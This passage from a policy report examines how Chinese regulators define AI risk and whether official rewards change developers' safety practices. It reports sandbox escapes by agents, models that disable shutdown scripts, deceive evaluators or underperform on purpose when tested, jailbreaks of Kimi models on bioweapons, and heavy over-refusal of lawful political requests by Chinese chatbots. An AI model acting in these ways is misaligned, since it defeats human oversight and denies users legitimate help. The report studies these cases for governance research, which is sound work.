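Testers can also write questions that no developer has seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did this for a software engineering benchmark, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That benchmark measures ability, but CAICT or the MIIT centre could use the same method to test safety. They could still invite companies to suggest risks and testing methods, as long as their own staff wrote the final questions and replaced them after each round.

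## Which risks the state asks firms to control

Officials can reward a developer only for controlling the risks they choose to check. They describe those risks with the word *anquan* (安全), which covers much more than "AI safety" usually does in English.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security, so translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". CSET translated the title of TC260's 2024 document on generative AI as *Basic Safety Requirements*, while Singer and Sheehan call the draft "Basic Security Requirements". CAICT used both words in the English title of its 2025 commitments framework, where the Chinese has only *anquan*.

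Chinese officials define AI risk broadly enough to include threats to political security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in a September 2026 magazine article, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 summarised in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He put political security first and warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and AI-written posts to spread rumours and weaken the political system. He put cyberattacks second and cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos as one example. The others were leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare.

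TC260 also counts foreign export controls as an *anquan* risk, because they could cut Chinese developers off from chips and software. Slow growth can count as a risk too. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled one analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles. On that view, a rule that delays a new model itself harms *anquan*.

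A company that promised a foreign partner to strengthen AI *anquan* could therefore keep its promise by improving its political filters. The partner would do better to name the risk it cares about, such as loss of control (失控) or catastrophic risk (灾难性风险), both terms that appear in TC260's latest framework.

### The 31 risks in the filing standard

The official definition has the most force in the filing standard, because the CAC can hold back a service that does not meet it. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The last column gives the minimum number of test questions TC260 set for each risk in the 2024 version.

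| Category | Risks | What they cover | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other banned content | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
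| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 20 |
| Answers unfit for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers; unreliable answers | 20 |

None of the 31 risks is a frontier risk, and only two, privacy and personal information, concern personal data. Three are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. Chinese authorities often apply the bans on extremism, ethnic hatred and false information politically too, and including those would bring the number of political risks to six.

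The minimum number of questions followed the same priorities. Political, illegal and discriminatory content together needed at least 850, and the other 14 risks together needed at least 280. The separate bank of questions that a model should refuse had to cover only the first group.

A request for help in making a dangerous virus could still count as terrorism, harm to health or banned content. But a developer does not have to include such a request in its tests, and a wrong answer would hardly affect the result. If a developer puts ten questions about weapons into a bank of 2,000 and draws 1,000 at random, about five will come up. Dangerous answers to all five would lower the model's score by half a percentage point, and the standard tolerates unacceptable answers to 10 percent of the questions. Because the pass mark applies to an average over all risks, it is much better suited to frequent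 minor faults than to rare disastrous ones.

According to Singer and Sheehan, the specialised CAC teams that audited models mainly checked whether the models answered a high share of politically sensitive questions appropriately. Officials who question a chatbot themselves could also ask about weapons.

### What TC260 added in 2024 and 2025

TC260 covers more extreme dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published each September since 2024. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new binding law.

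The framework has covered loss of control from the start. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, version 1.0 did not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence.

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, went further on several subjects. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out open models, jobs and catastrophic risks. TC260 warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to prevent loss of control in extreme situations. It also warned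 that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones and that flaws in open models would spread to everything built on them, but the only remedy it proposed was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread.

Companies faced no penalty for ignoring either version of the framework. It matters to developers mostly as advance notice, because TC260 has turned parts of it into standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, has since described a draft TC260 standard that classifies AI applications by risk, with categories that mirror those of version 2.0.

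### The widening of 2026

In 2026 officials addressed agents and the most capable models through four further channels, which differ in legal force.

| Measure | Does it bind firms? | Penalty or reward | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI agents | Not by itself | No fines of its own; state promotion of agents in 19 fields | Issued 8 May 2026 |
| National standard for agent safety | Yes, once in force | Firms may not offer agents that fail it | In drafting; no date |
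| Warning by a CAC official | No | None | 1 September 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Regulators can measure firms against it; possible trust from customers | Published 14 September 2026 |

### The May 2026 policy on agents

The joint guidelines on agents from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*, aim both to standardize the use of agents and to promote their development. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the policy to the "AI plus" drive to spread AI through the economy, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for widespread use. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) reports 19 priority scenarios, including energy, healthcare,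 education, banking and the courts.

The agencies also named "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to Reuters, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. Users should know which decisions the agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

The term seems narrower than "loss of control", which Western researchers often use to mean an AI system that people can no longer correct or shut down. If a company's purchasing agent misreads an instruction and starts ordering a thousand machines instead of ten, the developer needs an alarm, a way to stop the agent and a way to cancel the orders. Those tools would also help against a more dangerous system, but only if it did not hide its actions or interfere with the alarm.

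Reuters describes these duties as requirements, but they appear in "implementation opinions", which are policy documents that normally apply from the day of issue. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministerial rules can create penalties, so the CAC would have to rely on other rules to fine a developer. Developers that follow the policy may find it easier to sell agents in the 19 fields, where many buyers are public bodies or state-owned companies. This would reward safer agents only if buyers such as hospitals and banks asked for evidence.

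Officials were also concerned about security in the traditional sense. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the policy came just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents.

### The mandatory standard for agents

The planned standard, roughly translated as Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications, would have much more force. The CAC oversees the project, and *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), in the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报, lists China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT as lead drafters. Two of the three had also helped draft TC260's guide on the secure use of AI.

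The drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, and regulators are to use them for supervision and market access. The newspaper lists the main dangers as information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. These dangers arise from a system's actions, whereas most of the filing standard concerns the text a chatbot writes.

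China's Standardization Law bars companies from selling or providing products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Compliance would therefore let a developer of public agents stay on the market, a far more valuable reward than a certificate from CAICT. The drafters have announced no date. The filing standard took about 17 months to go from public comment to entry into force. At that pace, an agent standard released for comment in January 2027 would take effect in mid-2028, though the CAC could move faster.

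The planned scope covers agents offered to the public, so a model that broke out of its developer's test environment before release would probably fall outside it.

The market regulator may introduce a second mandatory rule. In June it published seven national standards on how agents connect to each other, which Volcano Engine, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo helped draft. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet reports that the regulator plans to make the standard on agents' identity codes mandatory. A code would help investigators trace a harmful action to a particular agent, but it would not make the agent behave better.

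### The warning of 1 September and Framework 3.0

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems, according to Reuters. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a British government sandbox.

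Her remarks created no duty, but they showed developers what worried the regulator. Two weeks later the same concern appeared in an official document. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced that TC260 had released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September, under the administration's guidance and with help from research institutes and companies.

The section on models in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers behaviour that departs from what developers expect. A model might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The framework also cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their test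 scores.

The drafters also ask in the preface whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. They call for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. They now treat agents and robots as separate sources of risk, and have added a section on how AI is changing cyberattacks, including attacks that an agent decides to launch on its own while pursuing a legitimate task.

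In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework focused on flaws in AI itself and risks in its use, while version 2.0 put more emphasis on knock-on effects such as job losses. He said the new emphasis on agents was due to their ability to cause harm in the physical world.

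An appendix on managing AI agents would have companies give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that version 3.0 has five grades of risk and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test products under supervision and, on certain conditions, escape liability. Relief from liability could be a substantial reward for a firm that expects to make mistakes with a new product, but officials would first have to set up the sandboxes and decide which safety measures qualify a firm to take part.

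For now compliance is voluntary. Wen described the framework as a measuring stick for regulators to use on companies, and thought companies that follow it would earn more trust from customers. That trust depends on compliance being checked. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system combining company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted that regular professional testing was still behind on poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

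### Two readings of the change

Concordia AI head Brian Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Other observers see Beijing's definition moving closer to foreign concerns. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw closer convergence with American and British work in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 evaluations, which used software from the British AI safety institute.

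*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, gives this reading some support. Contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax worked on it alongside foreign researchers. Its five areas include catastrophic and existential risks, and it recommends tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, for harms that would be hard to reverse. But it presents its conclusions as scholarly views, and it ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing today.

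On the other reading, officials still decide what to enforce based on content control and economic growth. Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and doubt that this will change. They also judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety comes second to development and growth. The OhmyNews commentary argues that Americans fear technology will escape human control, while Beijing fears it will escape the order of state and society.

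Enforcement so far supports the second reading. The CAC holds back launches over the 31 risks in the filing standard, but a company would face no penalty for ignoring the framework's passages on self-replication and biological weapons. Other issues also compete for officials' attention. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes how quickly worry about unemployment has grown among the public and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior officials.

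Diplomacy also gives Beijing a reason to write about loss of control, whether or not it plans to enforce anything. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after TC260 published it, when answering questions about American researchers' warnings. Still, Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers, because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and had already built standards on version 1.0. Both reasons apply at least partly to version 3.0, which TC260 launched at the same annual event.

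Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy offers a way to judge which interpretation will prove right. They describe a cycle in which China's leaders loosen controls to help companies grow when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten them when they feel strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Investment and little regulation |
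| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, with a growing economy | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, with a weak economy | Unsettled |

In the earlier periods, officials' confidence and the state of the economy pushed policy in the same direction. Now officials feel strong enough to tighten the rules but need AI companies to help the economy, so Singer and Sheehan think Beijing's next moves are unusually hard to predict.

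The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 was mostly about information and the power of large companies. If officials tightened control again, they could now draw on a much longer list of risks. They have also shown that they will delay products. In 2023, according to Reuters, companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. If officials put growth first instead, the parts of the framework not backed by a standard would probably stay voluntary.

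Agent safety is the most likely exception because it serves both aims. A hospital will not buy an agent that might delete patient records, so a rule that makes agents easier to stop can also help firms sell them. Testing whether a model would help with biological weapons costs money and attracts few customers, so officials would need a reason other than growth to require it.

Companies can go further than the rules without waiting for officials. DeepSeek did so with a policy on systemic risk, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported in December 2026. But Singer and Sheehan warned in 2025 that closer attention from the Party could make developers more hesitant to depart from its unwritten norms on their own, even on frontier safety, where they used to have wide latitude.

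## Whether official favour has changed what firms do

The CAC's approval depends far more on how a chatbot answers political questions than on frontier risks, so if official rewards shape what companies do, the effect should be clearest in how their chatbots handle politics. Companies that take precautions against frontier risks probably have other reasons.

### Political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No American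 model refused more than 2.8 percent.

Some Chinese models also gave false answers instead of refusing. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the government imprisoned, one model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

These gaps could exist because Chinese developers had weaker models or different customers. To check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, which Chinese sources discuss openly. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these, so general quality cannot explain the whole gap.

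The timing also suggests that regulation made Chinese models refuse more. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four from before August 2023, when the CAC's Interim Measures took effect. American models from before and after that date differed little. But the three later Chinese models came from other companies, so the gap might reflect choices made by Zhipu, ChatGLM's developer. Comparing several versions from one company would give stronger evidence.

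Better evidence that official tests change models comes from a July 2024 *Financial Times* report, as summarised by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The CAC was then testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others with questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. Some models failed at first, and engineers had to train them further on new data. A conditional benefit should work this way, with companies changing their models in response to an official check.

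Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models with a more precise method in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The table gives the share of English requests that each group refused.

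| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more requests to mobilise others (59.7 percent) than requests that only expressed a view (32.6 percent). They even refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise activities in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors focus on posts that could bring people together and leave much criticism online. The models' restrictions were broader, as they refused about 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

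Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because letting through a forbidden answer is worse for them than turning away a harmless request. The filing standard only partly limits this. The questions it says a model should answer cover China's history and political system, so a developer probably loses nothing if its model refuses to help with a petition.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 percentage points smaller. This was partly because the models deflected more often, by redirecting the user or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so a test that counts only outright refusals would miss many of them.

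Political filtering can also interfere with ordinary business. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models with questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. It answered all 20 through an intermediary.

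The final results contain only 18 refusals among 23,736 answers from eight Chinese models, so the commercial cost of the filter behind them is probably small. No foreign customer would ask for such a filter, though, so Chinese rules are a more likely cause than customer demand.

The Kimi result suggests that some filtering takes place in the company's online service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's R1, found signs of the same in DeepSeek's service. When researchers asked in Chinese about 646 sensitive topics, the service returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer for some of them. Other restrictions seem to be part of the model itself. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an open model, refused questions that were sensitive in China but answered ones that were sensitive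 in France. Anyone who downloads a model with such restrictions is subject to them, wherever they live.

### Dangerous requests

Liu and colleagues also matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections or suppressing opponents, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. Chinese models were stricter than American ones on the political requests, by a margin 18.4 percentage points wider than on the non-political ones.

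That result could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared four Chinese models with four American ones. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and about 17 of those would produce a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Any developer has reasons to refuse to help rig an election, so these requests are less useful than the petitions for detecting the influence of Chinese rules.

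Chinese models can refuse direct requests for dangerous help very reliably. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a Moonshot model for FAR.AI, an independent research group. The model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but its safeguards failed when the researchers tried to bypass them.

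A developer could therefore appear careful about both politics and weapons if testers asked only direct questions. CAICT's own tests of open coding models had shown a similar weakness. Political restrictions are not especially strong either. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most political requests were not the hardest to get around. The filing standard mainly measures how a model answers a bank of questions, so a developer that wants approval has more reason to improve those first answers than to make its safeguards hard to defeat.

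Simple refusal counts can also make censorship look like safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how readily 19 models would help with influence operations, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. The researchers then tested 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including one about the Tiananmen crackdown, and concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

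A company index that gave points for every refusal would reward those developers for blocking true statements. Outsiders who want evidence of frontier safety should exclude political questions from the score or report them separately.

### What the AIIA signers disclosed

The signers' July 2025 accounts of their safety practices were self-reported. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, also relies on the companies' own accounts in its summary of safety measures at three signers. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development. For agents, it recommends limited permissions and human approval of important operations. Alibaba lists principles for its Qwen models, such as reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent describes a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations.

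These statements fit what the companies promised under the AIIA commitments, but Mint cites no outside check of any of them.

Only three of 13 Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published the results of risk tests, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek, which signed the AIIA commitments, reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks, but did not disclose the evaluations. The tests suggest that some people at DeepSeek take these risks seriously. They are weak evidence that official rewards changed what the firm does, because the AIIA commitments do not ask for tests of self-replication and the CAC does not require them for filing.

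A frontier safety policy that set risk thresholds like those in the Seoul Commitments, with safeguards for each, would give outsiders more to check. At least 12 companies had a frontier safety policy by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese companies that promised one at Seoul had published it.

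In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI gave Chinese companies a domestic model to copy, a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory wrote the framework for developers to adopt, but as a research institute it cannot require them to.

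DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on the risks of its open models came two years after the company signed the AIIA commitments. The delay makes it hard to attribute the policy to the signature alone. In that time TC260 had twice expanded its account of frontier risks, foreign testers had found problems in other Chinese models, and DeepSeek's own models had become more capable. Any of these could have prompted the policy.

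### Signers and non-signers

All developers of public chatbots need the CAC's approval, so the AIIA commitments should make little difference to political filtering. The tests are consistent with this. Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen come from firms that were among the first to sign the commitments. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was not on the first list, yet Kimi still treated a petition in China differently from one in Canada.

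Signing should matter more for voluntary safety work, but the evidence there is much thinner, and even the list of signers is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies signed the updated commitments in July 2025. Added to the 17 that signed in 2024, they make up the 22 signers that CAICT counted six months later. Zhang and colleagues don't name the five, so Moonshot may be one of them.

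Even with a complete list of signatories, Concordia's survey could not show whether signing made developers more likely to publish results. If nine of the 13 developers had signed, and all three that published results were among them, the pattern would be as favourable to the AIIA as possible, but it would still arise by chance 29 percent of the time. There are 286 ways to choose three companies from 13, and 84 of them include only signatories. Too few developers published results for a simple comparison to show an effect.

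Signers may also have differed from other companies before they signed. Large companies that sell to banks and government offices already need safety teams, and an industry alliance is also likely to approach them. Comparing Alibaba with a small start-up would mostly measure the difference in size.

Comparing each company's behaviour before and after the commitments would help, but only if the comparison included non-signers. Suppose testers found that signers' models helped with 20 percent of dangerous requests before December 2024 and 8 percent a year later. If non-signers' rate fell from 20 to 10 percent over the same period, signing would explain only 2 of the 12 points. Better training methods or pressure from foreign customers might explain the rest.

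### Moonshot's models in 2026

The first of Moonshot's two public safety problems in 2026 was Kimi K3's escape from a British government sandbox, which the American company Frontier Security reported in August. Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in incidents similar to Kimi K3's, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Chinese developers. But according to Moon's (2026) *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the testers used a version of Kimi K3 that was already public, unlike in the American cases.

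The second problem was dangerous answers. In July the British security company Mindgard found that it could bypass the safeguards of two Kimi models and get the models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and welcomed outside testing. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Moonshot did not dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them.

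Press reports of the two cases mention no inquiry, warning or penalty from a Chinese regulator, although officials may have spoken to Moonshot privately. Chinese authorities have criticised the company by name before. In May 2025, according to the South Korean broadcaster KBS, a national cybersecurity centre announced that Moonshot's Kimi was accessing data unrelated to its functions and that Zhipu's chatbot was collecting more information than users had agreed to. The centre was enforcing existing rules on personal data, and its campaign had identified 132 apps. It had no comparable rule against a model that could be persuaded to discuss biological weapons.

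Officials responded to the general danger rather than to individual Chinese firms. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Wang Lihong named no company in a September warning about sandboxes. In an article that month, the state security minister named only American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Moonshot then took a precaution that weakened its model's hacking ability. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used in later training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent.

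The comparison between two versions of one model is more informative than a general promise to manage risk, because it shows how much ability the company gave up. But nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. Moonshot had also decided only to limit how much hacking ability the new release added, and the new model still outperformed its predecessor.

### Why Moonshot might have held back

Moonshot took the precaution while Beijing was preparing new controls on AI exports. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Publishing a model's weights (the files needed to run it) makes them available abroad, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model good at hacking could risk breaking the proposed rules.

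Moonshot must have planned the training before the draft appeared, but it may have known what was coming. Government departments had been consulting companies since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If the ban explains Moonshot's decision, Beijing changed a company's behaviour on a frontier risk by threatening its access to foreign users. That would be a much stronger incentive than recognition from the AIIA.

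For now, permission to export does not seem to depend on a safety test. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a temporary registration that lets them release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, lists the information exporters must provide: the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. A developer could provide all of this without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

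Foreign customers may have mattered too. Moonshot's models had just received bad publicity abroad, and a company that wants foreign businesses to run its models has reason to show that it takes hacking seriously, even without any action from Beijing. This explanation also fits Moonshot's decision to publish figures in a form that foreign researchers would recognise.

Moonshot's own researchers may also have wanted the change. Engineers who work on a model know its abilities before anyone else, and what Moonshot's staff saw in their tests might have worried them. DeepSeek's undisclosed evaluations are harder to explain as an attempt to please customers or officials, although companies may share such results with officials privately.

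All three explanations predict roughly the same public behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart from the K3.1 Pro case. Internal records of when and why Moonshot decided to remove the data would be far more useful than its announcement.

### Shared technology and training data

Chinese models' behaviour may come partly from development methods used everywhere. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, describes accusations by American officials and Anthropic that Moonshot had trained its models on the output of American ones. Moonshot denied this. If any Chinese developer did so, its model could also have learned the American model's refusals of dangerous requests, without the company or its regulator deciding that it should.

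The failures may also have common causes. Bengio and colleagues described safeguards for open models as immature in general, partly because users can modify a model after downloading it. In an update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Moonshot's problems are therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies neglect frontier risks more than others do.

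Training data also complicates the political findings. Censors have removed much political discussion from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may know less and repeat official views. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports on research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more requests about China than about other places, although they don't need the CAC's approval.

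But training data cannot easily explain the size of the gap. Pan and Xu found that the language of a question made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Chinese models refused requests about China almost four times as often as American ones.

Russia is a partial comparison because it also controls political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), researchers asked models about political figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian. They caution that a model may also decline because it doesn't recognise a name.

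A company that filters its chatbot's political answers to win approval and one that does so to avoid losing approval are responding to the same official power, so fear of punishment is not really a separate explanation for the filtering. But a company seeking approval can stop once it passes the test, while one that fears an unpredictable reaction may keep adding restrictions. This could explain why models refuse even to organise support for the government.

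### Data that would separate the explanations

Outside researchers could do some of the missing testing without Beijing's help. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published many open models, and versions from before and after December 2024, when the firms signed the commitments, can still be run. Researchers could put the same dangerous requests to each version and compare any change in the responses with the change in open models from companies that did not sign. The main difficulty would be finding enough non-signers with models from both periods. The tests would also miss any safeguards that companies add only to their online services.

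To study the political question, researchers could instead put identical prompts to a company's separate services in China and abroad. If both ran on the same model, large differences in their answers would point to Chinese rules, because training data would affect both in much the same way. Similar answers would be harder to interpret, since a company might apply one set of rules everywhere to save money.

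CAICT could provide better evidence on the AIIA commitments by publishing its safety results with company names and test dates. Repeated results for the same companies would show whether signers improved faster than others. An independent auditor could also check a few of the July 2025 disclosures, for example by confirming which releases a company's safety team had delayed or changed, and when the team was set up, since a team that existed before December 2024 would not count as an effect of signing.

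The CAC's unpublished filing records would be the best evidence of how its approval process changes what firms do. Even anonymised totals would show how many of the changes officials requested concerned political content and how many, if any, concerned weapons or cyberattacks.

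## Whether outsiders should aim inducements at Beijing or at the firms

Chinese officials decide whether a developer can launch a chatbot, but so far they have used that power mainly to control content. A foreign government, charity or large customer that wants more work on frontier risk could offer an inducement, meaning something of value in exchange for making or keeping a safety commitment. It could make the offer to a developer such as Zhipu, to a state-linked body such as CAICT or CnAISDA, or to the central government.

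| Target | What it wants from abroad | What it can deliver | How outsiders could check | How the offer could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers, computing power, a good name among researchers | Published safety frameworks, tests before release, limits on a model's dangerous abilities | Read the framework; test the models that anyone can download | The firm takes the benefit at signing and stops there, or officials object |
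| CAICT, CnAISDA and its members | Standing abroad, joint research, foreign testing methods | Shared tests, results, advice to officials | Run the same tests on the same models | They cannot make a firm take part, and CAICT seldom names the firms it tests |
| Central government | Access to chips, a say in global rules, stable relations with Washington | Permission for firms to cooperate; rules that bind every developer | Read new rules and standards; compare models before and after | Officials change nothing, reward content control, or trade safety against chips |

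### What developers want from abroad

Foreign governments can already set conditions for access to their markets. Zhang and colleagues describe how this works in the European Union, where developers of very capable models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Developers that don't sign have to prove this another way. Signers promise to write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks.

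These rules apply to both American and Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer can treat them as an ordinary cost of selling abroad. They put less pressure on a developer that only publishes open models. If a German company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may have no European income to lose.

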